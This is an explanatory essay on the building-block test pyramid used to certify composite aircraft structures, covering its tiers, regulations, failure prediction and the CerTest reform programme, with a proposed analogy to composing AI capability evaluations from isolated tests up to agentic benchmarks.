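# The building-block test pyramid for composite structures and the composition of AI capability evaluations

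## The tiers of composite testing and their AI counterparts

Aircraft manufacturers usually use the building-block approach to show that a composite structure is strong enough to fly. A composite here is carbon or glass fibre in a plastic resin. Manufacturers stack thin layers of it, called plies, with the fibres running in chosen directions, and cure the stack into a solid laminate. To learn how strong a composite wing is, engineers break many small strips of laminate, then fewer pieces that contain a hole or a joint, then sections of real structure. Finally, they load one or two complete wings or airframes. Before each round they calculate the expected results, and afterwards they compare them with the actual results. The approach is commonly called the "test pyramid" because it has many small tests at the bottom and a few large ones at the top.

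People who evaluate AI systems have a similar problem. Testing one skill in a language model is cheap and quick, but they usually want to know how the model will perform when it is connected to software tools and left to work through a long task. Aircraft engineers have spent decades studying when small tests justify a claim about a large structure, so their practice is a good place to look for the conditions that a similar approach to AI evaluation would have to meet.

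### Why neither tests nor calculations suffice

An airliner's wing has to carry loads in different directions from gusts, manoeuvres and landings. It must do so hot and cold, dry and after years of soaking up moisture, and with small dents that inspectors miss. It is also full of holes, joints and changes of thickness, each of which can fail in more than one way. According to MIL-HDBK-3F's *Building Block Approach for Composite Structures*, a chapter of the US military's composites handbook, testing every combination of geometry, loading, environment and failure mode would be prohibitively expensive. Calculation alone cannot replace the tests, because the available methods cannot predict the result under every set of conditions.

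A full-scale test also provides less information than its price suggests. The wing breaks in one place and in one way, and the handbook warns that the result holds only for that failure mode, which may not be the critical one in a different environment. For example, pulling a wing apart at room temperature does not show how it would behave under compression in hot, humid conditions.

Manufacturers used the building-block approach on metal aircraft long before composites arrived, but it matters more for composites because they are more vulnerable than metal in several ways. A laminate is strong along its fibres and weak between its plies, where only resin holds it together. Small forces that peel the plies apart can therefore do disproportionate damage, and MIL-HDBK-3F describes these forces as arising "insidiously in full-scale built-up structures". In metal, an overloaded spot at the edge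 of a hole also stretches slightly and passes load to the surrounding material, which happens much less in a composite.

Processing also matters, because the factory makes the material and the part together, and the composite acquires its final properties as the part cures. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Composite Aircraft Structure* (2009) warns that the same composite may behave very differently depending on how the manufacturer processes it. A substitute material can pass every qualification test that the original passed and still yield parts that don't meet the original requirements.

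The last difficulty is that composite structures can fail in many ways. Fibres snap, plies separate, stiffeners peel off the skin, and bolts tear through their holes. Which failure comes first depends partly on temperature and moisture. Hot and wet conditions soften the resin, while cold makes it brittle, and the FAA notes that the worst environment for one structural detail may not be the worst for another.

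### One wing, four tiers

The *coupon*, at the bottom of the pyramid, is a small, simple specimen, usually a flat strip of laminate, that laboratories test in large numbers. *Composites testing as part of a building block approach, Part 1*, a column in the trade magazine CompositesWorld, describes two main uses for coupon tests. Engineers first screen candidate materials. Once they have chosen one and fixed the manufacturing process, they measure its strength, and how much that strength varies, across several production batches, in cold conditions and in hot, wet ones.

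For a part whose failure would destroy a production aircraft, the military handbook's guideline is eight specimens from each of five lots of material, or 40 for every type of test. Running five types of test on three laminates in three environments, for example, would take 1,800 specimens. Real programmes look for ways to test less. For the carbon-fibre tail of its 777, Boeing drew its strength statistics from room-temperature tests and used smaller data sets to work out the corrections for environment. Even so, its database covered up to 16 batches of material and about 25 ply arrangements, according to MIL-HDBK-3F.

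The statistics yield an *allowable*, a strength set low enough to cover the scatter. A B-basis allowable is one that at least 90% of the material should exceed, with 95% confidence; an A-basis allowable raises the 90% to 99%. Engineers then adjust the allowable for the conditions in the actual structure to get the *design value*, the strength or strain they may rely on when sizing a part.

An *element* adds one structural feature. For a wing, CompositesWorld's *Composites testing as part of a building block approach, Part 2* gives the examples of a stiffener pulled off a piece of skin, a region where plies end and the laminate gets thinner, and a bolted or bonded joint. Tests at this tier show how the feature affects the material's strength and by which mode it fails. Designers shape each specimen to fail in a single mode, because a mixture would be hard to interpret. Calculation cannot replace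 some of these tests. According to the military handbook, for example, no available method reliably predicts when a stiffener will peel off. For the most critical parts, the handbook recommends six specimens for every type of stiffener and six for every type of joint.

The border between the two lowest tiers is slightly blurred. Laboratories test strips with an open hole in the same quantities as coupons, and the FAA's definition of a coupon includes small specimens of generic joints. The FAA uses a separate term, "detail", for a feature specific to one design, such as a major access hole. For the comparison with AI, the useful distinction is between plain material and material with one added complication.

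A *subcomponent* is an assembly of several elements, such as a length of spar (the beam that runs along the inside of the wing), a panel with several stiffeners, or a short box cut from the middle of the wing. Engineers test it to learn how the features share load once they are joined, and whether forces appear that were absent from smaller specimens. The handbook's guideline is to test four box beams or cylinders under static load and six more under repeated load.

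Boeing did far more than that for the 777 tail. The handbook reports 305 subcomponent tests (its rows add up to 304), including 110 on major bolted joints and 90 on rib details. Coupons could not have replaced these tests. Boeing took its design values for impact damage mainly from subcomponents, because the worst place to dent a tail is typically the edge of an access hole or the skin directly over a stiffener, and a coupon is a flat strip with neither feature.

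The top tier is the *full-scale article*, a complete wing, fuselage section or airframe tested under design loads. The FAA calls a complete wing a "component", a term easily confused with the components of a software system. Limit load is the highest load engineers expect in service. *Ultimate load*, normally 1.5 times as high, is what the structure must carry without failing. Engineers test whether the whole structure bends, shares its load and holds as the analysis predicted when all the loads act together. For the most critical structure, the handbook suggests nine tests on large sections with the aircraft's true contours, followed by three proof tests at full scale.

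Because there are few such articles, engineers run many tests on each one. Boeing dented a nearly complete horizontal tail, put it through the equivalent of 100,000 flights and loaded it to ultimate. It then added visible damage, simulated another 8,000 flights, sawed through parts of the spars, repaired them, loaded the tail to ultimate again and finally pulled it down until it broke. The part of the later production-tail test that certification required went only to limit load, to check the calculated strains and deflections.

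MIL-HDBK-3F gives a firm statistical basis for the number of coupons, but describes the numbers at higher levels as "somewhat arbitrary" and based on experience, judgment and cost. The shape of the pyramid also depends on the product. According to CompositesWorld, a maker of composite bicycle frames can afford to break whole frames and may do that instead of running large coupon programmes.

### The guidance and its legal standing

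The FAA first published guidance on composite structures in *Composite Aircraft Structure* (1978), well before the date histories usually start from. It called for manufacturers to load complete sections to ultimate load, unless experience with similar designs had shown that analysis backed by subcomponent tests was adequate. It also allowed them to use coupon tests to account for moisture and temperature. The agency replaced it with advisory circular *AC 20-107A* on 25 April 1984. European regulators adopted its structural content almost word for word, and their version defined coupon, element, detail, subcomponent and component much as engineers do now.

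The tiers therefore had official names by 1984, but the regulators had not yet described the pyramid as a method. A chapter of MIL-HDBK-3F, written when EASA's predecessor, the Joint Aviation Authorities, still worked alongside the FAA, described it at length but also said that practice was far from uniform. Civil guidance for aeroplanes did not include a paragraph on the building-block approach until its next revision. EASA's *Color-Coded Scheme for Review of Draft AC 20-107B/AMC 20-29 Content*, which compares the old text with the draft, shows that the drafters took most of that paragraph from existing guidance on helicopters.

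Ilcewicz and Cheng (2015), in *Development of AC 20-107B*, trace that revision to a meeting at Gatwick in March 2003 rather than to an accident. Specialists from the British, French, Italian and American authorities agreed there that the 1984 circular needed harmonising and updating. AC 20-107B followed on 8 September 2009. The circular had grown from 11 pages to 37 (FAA, 2015). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's counterpart, *AMC 20-29 Composite Aircraft Structure* (EASA, 2010), took effect on 26 July 2010 with harmonised technical content.

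The guidance has changed little since then. The FAA issued an amended version, *Composite Aircraft Structure* (2010), on 24 August of that year, and the standards library EverySpec still listed it as active in August 2026. The agency's web entry for *AC 20-107B* (2009) showed no cancellation in September 2025. EASA's online rules still carried AMC 20-29 in July 2026 under the original 2010 decision. An EASA presentation had listed "Next Steps for 2025" for the composite guidance, but EASA had not replaced the text by July 2026.

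The binding rules on strength are in the aviation regulations, and each of these documents sets out one acceptable way of complying with them, though a manufacturer may propose another. The FAA describes two ways to prove static strength. One is *analysis supported by test*, in which the regulator accepts a calculation because the method has correctly predicted test results. The other relies on the large test itself, with an *overload factor*, which is extra load to cover the variation that validated analysis has not covered.

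### From airframe to agent

One example can introduce the vocabulary of AI capability evaluations. Suppose a calendar program crashes whenever someone enters 29 February, and a user reports the fault.

A *model* is the trained neural network, which takes in text and produces text. Given the fault report, it can suggest a repair, but it cannot open a file. *Tools* are the programs that let it act, such as a file search, an editor and a command line for running the calendar's tests. The *scaffold*, also called a harness, is the software around the model. It supplies the instructions and the fault report, runs the tools the model requests, returns the results, records the work so far and determines when to stop. An *agent* is the model, scaffold and tools acting together over many steps.

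In a typical run, the agent might search for the code that handles dates, read several files, write a short test that triggers the crash, edit a function, run all the tests, find that the edit has broken the weekly view, and try again. The test that triggers the crash is a *milestone*, an intermediate state that the agent must reach to finish.

An evaluator could measure this ability with an *isolated-capability test* or an *agentic benchmark*. In the first, the evaluator would give the model the faulty function and ask for a corrected version in a single exchange, with no tools or history. In the second, the evaluator would give the complete agent a series of fault reports, each with the whole program attached, and grade the code that the agent leaves behind.

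The table matches these to the tiers of the pyramid. This matching is a proposal that still needs to be tested, and no regulator or standards body has endorsed it.

| Composite tier | What engineers learn | Proposed AI counterpart | In the calendar example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupon | Strength of the material and its scatter | Isolated-capability test, repeated many times | Correct one faulty function shown in the prompt |
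| Element | Effect of one structural feature | One step with one complication, such as a tool | Find the faulty file with a search tool |
| Subcomponent | How joined features share load | A chain of steps up to a milestone | Get from the report to a test that triggers the crash |
| Full-scale article | Behaviour of the whole under combined loads | Agentic benchmark run on the complete agent | Get from the report to a repair that passes all tests |
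| Structural analysis, which links the tiers | What the next test should show | Unknown | Unknown |

Some features of composite testing apply well to AI evaluation. Isolated AI tests, like coupon tests, are cheap enough to repeat, and repetition shows the scatter in a model's answers as well as the average. The aircraft rule that specimens must come from the production process also applies. If the evaluator and the customer use different scaffolds, the benchmark measures a different agent from the one the customer uses.

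The analogy fits poorly on cost. An aircraft manufacturer builds a pyramid largely because wings are so expensive to break, whereas evaluators can run a complete agent on a short repair task many times. An agent with short tasks is therefore closer to the bicycle frame than to the wing, and a bicycle maker can simply test more whole frames. This approach works less well for agents when tasks take days or weeks, or when a failure would do real damage. An agentic benchmark is also less of a full-scale test than it seems, because it covers a selection of tasks prepared in advance, and users will bring others.

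The bottom row is the hardest to match in AI evaluation. Engineers get from coupon to wing by calculation. They put the measured stiffness of the laminate into a computer model of the wing, apply the loads, work out the strain at every rib and bolt hole, and compare it with the design value for that spot. They can therefore predict how a panel should behave before they test it, and they correct the method if the prediction is wrong. If the model in the calendar example repairs 95 out of 100 isolated functions, that figure alone does not determine how many fault reports the agent will resolve. To predict one from the other, an evaluator needs *composition*, a prediction about the whole derived from tests of its parts by a stated rule. What, if anything, does the job of structural analysis between the AI levels?

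## How tests at one tier support predictions for the next

In aircraft, structural analysis can link the tiers because engineers test the calculation method as well as the structure. They first calibrate the method, using tests on simple specimens to determine its unknown quantities, and then predict how a more complicated article will behave. If the test matches the prediction, they have some reason to trust the method on structures of that kind. If it doesn't, they correct the method and run another test to check the correction.

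A correct prediction is stronger evidence for a calculation when it is made before the test, because it could have been wrong. An engineer who has already watched a panel break can usually adjust the calculation until it gives the right load, so the agreement proves very little.

Engineers check how the structure carries load and how it fails, as well as the load at which it breaks. Strain gauges, small sensors glued to the surface, measure how much the material stretches at many points, which shows whether the load is distributed as calculated. After the test, engineers check how and where the article failed. Suppose they predict that a panel will tear at a bolt hole under 50 tonnes, and it breaks at that load, but because a stiffener has peeled off the skin. The predicted load was right only by luck. The calculation missed the peeling and could be badly wrong for the next panel if its bond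 is slightly weaker.

### Stiffness carries upward better than strength

Engineers can calculate the stiffness of a laminate quite well from the stiffness of a single ply and the directions of the plies in the stack, but strength is much harder to predict. Feraboli's 2009 article in the *Journal of Aircraft*, *Composite Materials Strength Determination Within the Current Certification Methodology for Aircraft Structures*, describes four decades of theories that use the strength of the plies, or of the fibres and resin, to predict when a laminate will break. None had proved general enough for certifying large airliners. Plies inside a laminate affect one another in ways that tests on a single ply don't reveal, and curing leaves stresses in the material that are difficult to measure.

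Manufacturers therefore measure strength on coupons of the laminates they intend to use, rather than starting from the smallest possible piece. Feraboli lists 8,059 coupon and element tests for the tail of the Boeing 777. Only 235 of them measured ply properties, while 2,334 measured laminate strength and 3,025 dealt with bolted joints.

Engineers calculate the strain in each part of the structure, but they use tests to find how much strain each kind of detail can take. According to Feraboli, the methods of 2009 could not predict where damage would begin in a composite, or at what load. Manufacturers therefore assumed that the damage was already there. They put artificial flaws in the worst places and measured how much strength remained.

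### A plate with a hole

Calculating the strength of a plate with a hole illustrates the cycle. In a wide plate that is equally stiff in every direction, the stress at the edge of a round hole is three times the stress far away, whatever the size of the hole. A *quasi-isotropic* laminate, whose fibres are spread evenly over several directions, behaves this way when pulled in its own plane. If it were perfectly brittle, any hole would cut its strength to a third. In experiments, small holes reduce its strength by less than this, and by less than large holes do.

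According to Lin's *Lecture Notes on Composite Fracture Models* (2010), Waddoups, Eisenmann and Kaminski tried to explain this in 1971 with a theory of fracture borrowed from metals. In that theory, fracture toughness should be the same for every specimen of a given material, but they obtained one value from holes less than half an inch across and a different value from larger holes. An engineer who had calibrated the theory on small holes would therefore have made wrong predictions for large ones.

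Whitney and Nuismer (1974), in *Stress Fracture Criteria for Laminated Composites Containing Stress Concentrations*, proposed rules that need only two measured quantities, the strength of the plain laminate and a short distance, *d*. Their point-stress rule predicts that the plate fails when the stress at a distance *d* from the edge of the hole reaches the strength of the plain laminate. The peak stress is the same beside every hole, but stress falls faster with distance from a small hole, so it is lower at *d*. According to Lin, a larger hole weakens the plate more because it puts more material under high stress, which makes a weak spot there more likely, and because the load has less opportunity to shift into the surrounding material.

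The formula follows in one step from the known pattern of stress beside a round hole. At a distance *r* from the centre of a hole of radius *R*, the stress is 1 + ½(*R*/*r*)² + 1½(*R*/*r*)⁴ times the stress far away. At the edge, where *r* equals *R*, that comes to 3. Setting *r* to *R* + *d*, and the stress there to the strength of the plain laminate, gives:

strength with hole ÷ strength without hole = 2 ÷ (2 + *x*² + 3*x*⁴), where *x* = *R* ÷ (*R* + *d*)

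*A New Merit Function for Evaluating the Flaw Tolerance of Composite Laminates* (Mikulas and Sumpter, 1999), a report for NASA, uses the same formula with an extra term for laminates that are stiffer in one direction than in another. The extra term is zero for a quasi-isotropic laminate. The formula also gives sensible limits, with a ratio of 1 for a vanishingly small hole and close to one third for a very large one.

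In an invented but realistic example, plain coupons break at 600 megapascals (MPa), and wide plates with a hole of 3 mm radius break at 360 MPa. The ratio is 0.6, so 2 + *x*² + 3*x*⁴ must equal 3.33. That makes *x* about 0.721 and *d* about 1.16 mm. These results are not yet evidence for the rule, which was bound to fit them because the engineer used the two measurements to set its two adjustable quantities.

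The engineer then predicts the strength of a plate with a hole of 6 mm radius. Here *x* is 6 ÷ 7.16, or 0.838, so the ratio is 0.478 and the predicted strength is about 287 MPa. If hole size made no difference, the plate would still hold 360 MPa, and if the laminate were perfectly brittle, it would hold only 200 MPa. A measured strength close to 287 MPa would therefore count against both alternatives and in favour of the rule. A result of 330 MPa would mean that the distance measured on the smaller hole doesn't work for the larger one.

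How closely a test result should match the prediction depends on the scatter in strength. Feraboli gives a variation of 6–10% for failures in which fibres break. At 8%, the strength of a single plate could easily differ from the true average by 23 MPa in either direction, while the average of five plates would typically be within about 10 MPa. The engineer should therefore break several plates, and decide beforehand how large a difference from the prediction is acceptable.

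In *Uniaxial Failure of Composite Laminates Containing Stress Concentrations* (1975), published a year after their rule, Nuismer and Whitney described the existing support for it as limited and reported new tests. The tests covered glass and graphite fibres, two ply arrangements, and both round holes and sharp cracks of several sizes.

### When the prediction misses

The textbook chapter *Open-Hole Tensile and Compressive Strengths of Laminates* (2003) reports measurements on a quasi-isotropic carbon laminate. The third column below corrects for the narrow width of the specimens. The last column gives the distance *d*, calculated from the chapter's figures, at which the point-stress rule matches each result.

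| Hole radius (mm) | Measured strength (MPa) | Strength relative to plain laminate, corrected for width | *d* needed to match (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hole | 607 | 1 | n/a |
| 1.6 | 437 | 0.73 | 1.07 |
| 2.5 | 376 | 0.64 | 1.14 |
| 3.3 | 348 | 0.62 | 1.38 |

If the rule were exactly right, *d* would be the same for every hole, but it grows with the radius. An engineer who had calibrated on the smallest hole would have predicted about 342 MPa for the largest, against a corrected measurement of about 375 MPa. The prediction would have been 9% too low, which is an error on the safe side.

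The chapter describes a modified rule from Pipes and colleagues, in which *d* increases with the radius of the hole. The modified rule fits the measurements very well, but a good fit would be expected because it has an extra adjustable quantity and was fitted to only three hole sizes. A better test would use a hole size that wasn't used in the fitting. At a radius of 6 mm, the original rule calibrated on the smallest hole predicts a strength of about 284 MPa for this laminate, and the modified rule predicts about 323 MPa. Testing a few plates with holes of that radius could probably show which prediction is closer.

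Later work showed that a calibration holds over a narrower range than its inventors hoped. Whitney and Nuismer had assumed that *d* was a property of the material, regardless of the specimen's shape. Mikulas and Sumpter say that engineers need to measure it for each laminate, though 0.04 inches (about 1 mm) had given good results for graphite fibre in epoxy. Feraboli describes manufacturers using separate distances for tension and compression, and also for empty holes and holes containing a bolt.

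Camanho, Maimí and Dávila (2007), in *Prediction of size effects in notched laminates using continuum damage mechanics*, go further and say that the distance must be measured for each lay-up and geometry. They pulled apart quasi-isotropic plates with holes from 2 to 10 mm in diameter, each plate six times as wide as its hole. The strength fell by 32.8% from the smallest hole to the largest. A simple check on the peak stress would have predicted no fall, because the plates had the same proportions.

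They prefer a computer model that simulates the damage as it spreads from the hole. In their comparison, it predicted the effect of size more accurately than the point-stress rule did. It needed no calibration on plates with holes, though it does need other measurements, such as the energy required to crack the material. Better physics can therefore reduce calibration at each tier, but engineers still have to check the predictions against a test. They also cite experiments by Green and colleagues in which larger holes made a laminate stronger, because plies with the same direction lay together in thick blocks.

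### Margins, panels and whole structures

To size a real part, engineers compare what the material can take with what the structure will ask of it. The result is the *margin of safety*:

margin of safety = (design value ÷ calculated stress or strain at the required load) − 1

A margin of zero means that the part is just strong enough, and a negative margin means that it isn't. The plate with the 6 mm radius hole, for example, has a predicted average strength of 287 MPa. If scatter, heat and moisture reduce the design value to 230 MPa, and the calculated stress in the surrounding skin at ultimate load is 200 MPa, the margin is 230 ÷ 200 − 1, or 0.15, which means the design value is 15% higher than the stress. In practice engineers usually compare strains rather than stresses, and Feraboli describes them repeating the comparison for each ply and each fibre direction.

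Either number in the fraction could be wrong. The design value comes from tests of coupons and elements, which engineers can break in large numbers. The calculated stress depends on how the load spreads through the complete structure, which coupon tests cannot check.

A stiffened panel is the first test article that can show how skin and stiffeners interact, which a flat strip with a hole cannot. When a testing machine compresses the panel, the skin between two stiffeners may buckle, or bow sideways, and stop taking its share of any further load, so the stiffeners have to take more. The bowed skin also pulls at the line where it joins each stiffener. This pull acts across the plies, the direction in which a laminate is weakest.

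Before testing a panel, engineers predict the strain at every gauge, the load at which the skin will buckle, and how and where the panel will break. The measured strains can reveal an error even if the panel holds its target load. If the gauges on the stiffeners read 20% higher than predicted, the stiffeners are carrying more load than calculated, and their margins are smaller than predicted. According to Feraboli, tests at this tier serve almost exclusively to check methods that engineers have already calibrated at lower tiers. Boeing's programme for the 777 tail included 26 panels in compression, four in tension, and six in combined shear and compression.

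A laboratory frame holds a panel's edges differently than the rest of a fuselage does, and a real wing bends and twists at the same time. The FAA therefore wants tests on complete sections as the final check on combined loads, complicated load paths and some of the forces that act across the plies. For the A350, Airbus built a fuselage barrel as a demonstrator. According to *Smart(er) testing*, a presentation by Airbus engineers (van Doeselaar, Rabois and Leon-Dufour, 2015), its purpose was to confirm the results from panels and details in an assembled structure, including that size alone had introduced no new effect.

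Large tests also have limits. Pomerleau and Paris (2015), in *Some Thoughts on Strategies for Building Block Approach Development*, a presentation from the aircraft maker Bombardier, point out that a complete structure has only a limited number of critical places to put damage. It is also rarely practical to heat a complete structure and soak it in moisture. Small specimens are easy to heat and soak but cannot reproduce loads from several directions at once. Bombardier's engineers therefore planned tests both up from the materials and down from the full-scale test, identifying what that test could not show and assigning it to the tiers in between.

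### The two routes to proof

Paragraph 7 of the FAA's circular bases its conditions for accepting that a structure is strong enough on this practice. As in 1978, the default is to test complete sections to ultimate load unless experience with similar designs justifies relying on analysis. Smaller tests or tests of complete sections to lower loads may support that analysis.

Under *analysis supported by test*, the manufacturer must show, through tests on details, subcomponents and complete sections, that the analysis predicts local strains adequately. The validated analysis must then give a positive margin of safety everywhere on the structure. Manufacturers want this route because a validated calculation can cover every load case at every bolt hole, using the design values for hot, damp material, whereas a full-scale test applies a few load cases to one article.

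The other route, which the FAA calls "substantiated by tests", is for manufacturers who lack enough data from the lower tiers or haven't validated their analysis. They may prove the structure by loading it, but must multiply the load by an overload factor in case the test article is stronger than others from the same production line. For example, if the weakest acceptable wing could be 10% weaker than the test wing, the test wing must carry 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.11, times ultimate load. The manufacturer must justify the factor from tests or past experience, so this route also depends on knowing how much the material and the process vary.

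Engineers also use overload factors to compensate for testing a structure dry and at room temperature when its worst conditions are hot and damp. Smaller tests show how much strength heat and moisture take away, and engineers raise the load accordingly. Pomerleau and Paris give an illustrative example of an upper wing skin that can fail in three ways. A *reserve factor* is the margin of safety plus one, so the skin fails when the load reaches that multiple of ultimate load.

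| Way of failing | Reserve factor in worst conditions | Overload needed at room temperature | Reserve factor at room temperature | Ultimate load proved by a test at 1.14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt crushes the edge of its hole | 1.08 | 1.20 | 1.30 | 95% |
| Skin buckles | 1.10 | 1.04 | 1.14 | 110% |
| Skin tears at a filled hole | 1.15 | 1.10 | 1.27 | 104% |

In service, the bolt hole would fail first. To prove the hole's strength at room temperature, the engineers would have to apply 1.20 times ultimate load, but the skin buckles at 1.14, which ends the test. The test proves only 95% of the required strength at the bolt hole, so the engineers have to make up the rest by calculation or with smaller tests. Overloading has also changed which failure comes first, and someone who looked only at the broken wing would conclude that buckling was the main danger. Even with the extra load, engineers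 still need to analyze each failure to know what the test has proved.

### Why earlier full-scale tests matter

The FAA does not let a manufacturer with no relevant history skip the expensive full-scale tests and rely on analysis supported only by tests of coupons, elements and subcomponents. The experience that validates an analysis should include earlier ultimate-load tests on complete sections with similar designs, materials and load cases, and those tests should have shown that the method works at full size.

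The European rules that van Doeselaar and colleagues quote are similar. The certification standard for large aeroplanes allows structural analysis only where experience has shown the method to be reliable for that kind of structure. The accompanying guidance treats computer models of complex modern structures as reliable only after full-scale tests have validated them. "Full-scale" here means that the specimen has the same dimensions as the design, but it needn't be a complete airframe.

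Whether a manufacturer can rely on earlier tests therefore depends on what counts as a similar structure. The guidance normally requires new tests on large articles for "new structure", meaning structure whose behaviour existing analysis and past tests don't adequately predict. Airbus interprets this to mean that a manufacturer needs further tests only when the concept differs so much that no earlier evidence applies. For one vertical tail, the engineers compared the strains, the pattern of repeated loads and the permitted damage with those of earlier programmes, and concluded that past tests already covered the fatigue part of the new programme. When a design went beyond the company's experience, as on the A350, Airbus built large demonstrators of the fuselage, the outer wing and the root of the fin. This seems a reasonable way to use forty years of tests, but similarity is a matter of judgment,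 and Airbus has an obvious interest in running fewer tests.

### One fitting, proved both ways

Feraboli compares the two routes for a single carbon-fibre fitting that passes load from the skin and stiffeners into the joint at the side of the fuselage. The load pulls the fitting off-axis, so it bends as well as stretches. The fitting is 2 to 3.8 mm thick and takes bolts of two sizes. The comparison is a worked proposal, not an actual certification, but it gives a good idea of the cost of each route.

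To certify the fitting by test alone, the manufacturer bolts a finished one to a rigid frame and pulls it until it breaks, usually somewhat beyond ultimate load. The fitting passes if it exceeds the required load and fails in an acceptable way. The manufacturer doesn't calculate the stresses inside it, so the tests have to cover every source of variation using finished fittings. The plan uses about 60 fittings, including some made from different batches of fibre and resin, some tested in a chamber under hot-wet or cold-dry conditions, and some with artificial flaws, barely visible dents, oversized bolts or prior repeated loading.

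To certify the wing fitting by analysis, the manufacturer needs more than 1,000 coupon-level tests, many of them on plates with open or filled holes. The tests cover two thicknesses, three ply arrangements, and both tension and compression. Engineers use the results to find the point-stress distance *d* and the design values, then calculate the fitting's margins of safety. They might never break a fitting on its own. The manufacturer would usually check the calculation by testing the whole wing with the fitting installed, flaws and dents included.

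For a single unusual part, testing 60 fittings is clearly the better choice, and Feraboli agrees that testing alone is viable in that case. But if the manufacturer changes the shape of the fitting, the old results are of little use for predicting how the new one will behave, and it may have to build a new rig and repeat most or all of the 60 tests. The coupon data still apply to any part with similar features made from the same material by the same process. For the main structure of a wing or fuselage, where the number of variations is practically unlimited, Feraboli describes analysis supported by test as the only approach in use.

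A drawback of that reuse is that manufacturers often keep the same material from one aeroplane to the next, even when a newer one is available. They do so because a new material needs a full new set of design values, which usually takes several years to produce.

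## Where small-specimen tests fail to predict large structures

Reusing coupon data on a new aeroplane is useful only if the data are relevant to the strength of real structures. *Reshaping the testing pyramid*, a 2017 conference paper by Bull, Barton and colleagues, argued that coupon results "do not always translate well" to larger structures, although engineers base many design values and failure predictions on them. Several of these researchers went on to lead CerTest, a British programme to redesign the pyramid. The University of Bristol's *Current projects* page puts the programme's value at £6.9 million and lists Airbus, BAE Systems, GKN and Rolls-Royce among the partners.

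In *Certification for Design*, UKRI's record of the programme, the researchers argue for reform. They say that coupon tests, which make up the vast majority of certification tests, are slow and expensive and yield strain limits of "questionable relevance to the strength of large parts". At best, the structure ends up heavier than it needs to be, and at worst, several weaknesses combine and it fails early. They also say that the pyramid holds back new designs, because some improvements only matter in an assembled structure and current practice makes it hard to get credit for them.

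The criticism is only partly fair. Most specimens have no joints, stiffeners or curved corners, which is where large structures tend to have problems. But manufacturers need many coupons to measure scatter, and Boeing relied mainly on subcomponents for impact damage to the 777 tail.

### What CerTest built

CerTest's main test article is a C-spar, a carbon-fibre beam with a C-shaped cross-section. The universities designed and made it themselves, which avoided problems with their industrial partners' confidential designs. They tested versions with and without built-in defects under several kinds of load.

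A strain gauge measures one spot, so the researchers used cameras to cover the whole surface. In *digital image correlation*, software compares photographs taken before and during loading to measure how far each patch of the surface has moved. Thermal cameras detect the very small temperature changes that accompany changes in stress.

The team then combines the measurements with a computer model by Bayesian inference. They start with a range of plausible values for unknowns such as the material's stiffness, and give more weight to the values that reproduce the test results. The remaining spread shows how uncertain the next prediction is and helps them decide which test to run next.

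Laux, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Prediction of the Load Response of Composite Structures*, tried this on a small scale. They used a quasi-isotropic carbon laminate with a hole in the middle, held in a fixture that can apply tension, compression, shear, or shear combined with either of the other two. They calibrated their model on one test that combined tension with shear, one that combined compression with shear, and 100 computer simulations at other angles and loads. The model then predicted with high accuracy the initial response to pure shear, which they had left out of the calibration.

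This was a fairly easy prediction. As long as a laminate deforms in proportion to its load, engineers can add load cases. Adding the two calibration tests cancels the tension against the compression and leaves pure shear, so any sound model of this proportional range should have come close. The prediction also did not extend to failure, which Laux and colleagues named as their next step. Stiffness was also easier to predict than failure for the laminates in the previous section.

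According to UKRI, the team expected to complete its first full loop of testing and updating on the C-spar in April or May 2024, then move to a larger demonstrator. The researchers have modelled how the spars deform and fail, but the record gives no figures for how accurate the models were. They presented a road map towards certification by analysis at a meeting in April 2024 (Bristol Composites Institute, *CerTest Independent Advisory Board and Industrial Steering Group meeting*, 2024). UKRI lists the programme's end date as summer 2025, but the university lists it as 31 July 2026. CerTest has produced better ways to measure structures and calibrate models of them, but these results don't show that a manufacturer could skip a given set of coupon tests and still predict when a wing will break.

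### Why the large article behaves differently

Size matters even without a hole, because a larger piece of laminate is more likely to contain a bad flaw. Suppose that one coupon-sized piece in a thousand has such a flaw. A laboratory that breaks 40 coupons has about a 4% chance of testing one with the flaw, while a skin panel with the volume of 1,000 coupons has a 63% chance of containing one (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). The panel won't necessarily break at the flaw, because the load there may be low or the surrounding material may carry it instead.

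Some flaws also arise mainly in large parts. Bull and colleagues examined a thick composite part with wrinkles, where the fibres had buckled out of line. They used cameras to detect the wrinkles' harmful effect on the part under load, and X-ray scans confirmed this. A thin, flat coupon of the same material might have no wrinkles.

Real structures also carry several loads at once. Engineers can measure a laminate's strength in tension and in shear separately, but they need a rule to predict when it will fail under both. Suppose a load uses up 80% of the tensile strength and 70% of the shear strength. One rule assumes that the two don't affect each other, so it predicts failure at 125% of that load, when the tension reaches its limit. Another common type of rule adds the squares of the two fractions and predicts failure when the sum reaches 1. Here the sum is 0.64 + 0.49 = 1.13, so the laminate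 should already have failed, at about 94% of the load. The separate tests fit both rules equally well, and only a test under combined load can decide between them.

The World-Wide Failure Exercise, which Hinton, Kaddour and Soden began organising in Britain in the 1990s, tested leading theories for predicting laminate failure from ply properties. The theories' originators received the ply properties, lay-ups and loads for 14 problems covering glass-fibre and carbon-fibre laminates, many of them loaded in two directions. In the first round, they had to publish their predictions before seeing the measurements. The exercise eventually compared 19 theories. Their predictions for the same laminate differed widely, many missed the measured strength by tens of per cent, and no theory did well on every problem.

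These laboratory specimens were much simpler than a stiffened panel, but the theorists had to work from the properties of single plies. Manufacturers instead calibrate their predictions with measurements of whole laminates. The exercise therefore understates how accurate industrial predictions usually are, but it is strong evidence against skipping that calibration.

The way a laboratory holds a specimen can change the result too. In theory, a slender column buckles at four times the load when both ends are firmly clamped as when they are free to rotate. Real clamps fall between these two cases. *Bayesian Calibration of a Finite Element C-Spar Model Using Digital Image Correlation* (2023), by CerTest researchers, represents the C-spar's imperfect clamps as springs of unknown stiffness. It estimates the spring stiffness, the lengthwise stiffness of the material and the thickness of the plies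 from compression tests.

That is more realistic than assuming a perfect clamp, but a stiffer clamp and a stiffer material can have similar effects on how far the spar bends, so the model might fit the test with the wrong combination of the two. This would hardly matter in the laboratory, but it would make predictions wrong for an aeroplane, where the material is the same but the clamp is gone. Images of the whole surface should help to tell the two effects apart, because they supply thousands of measurements instead of a few.

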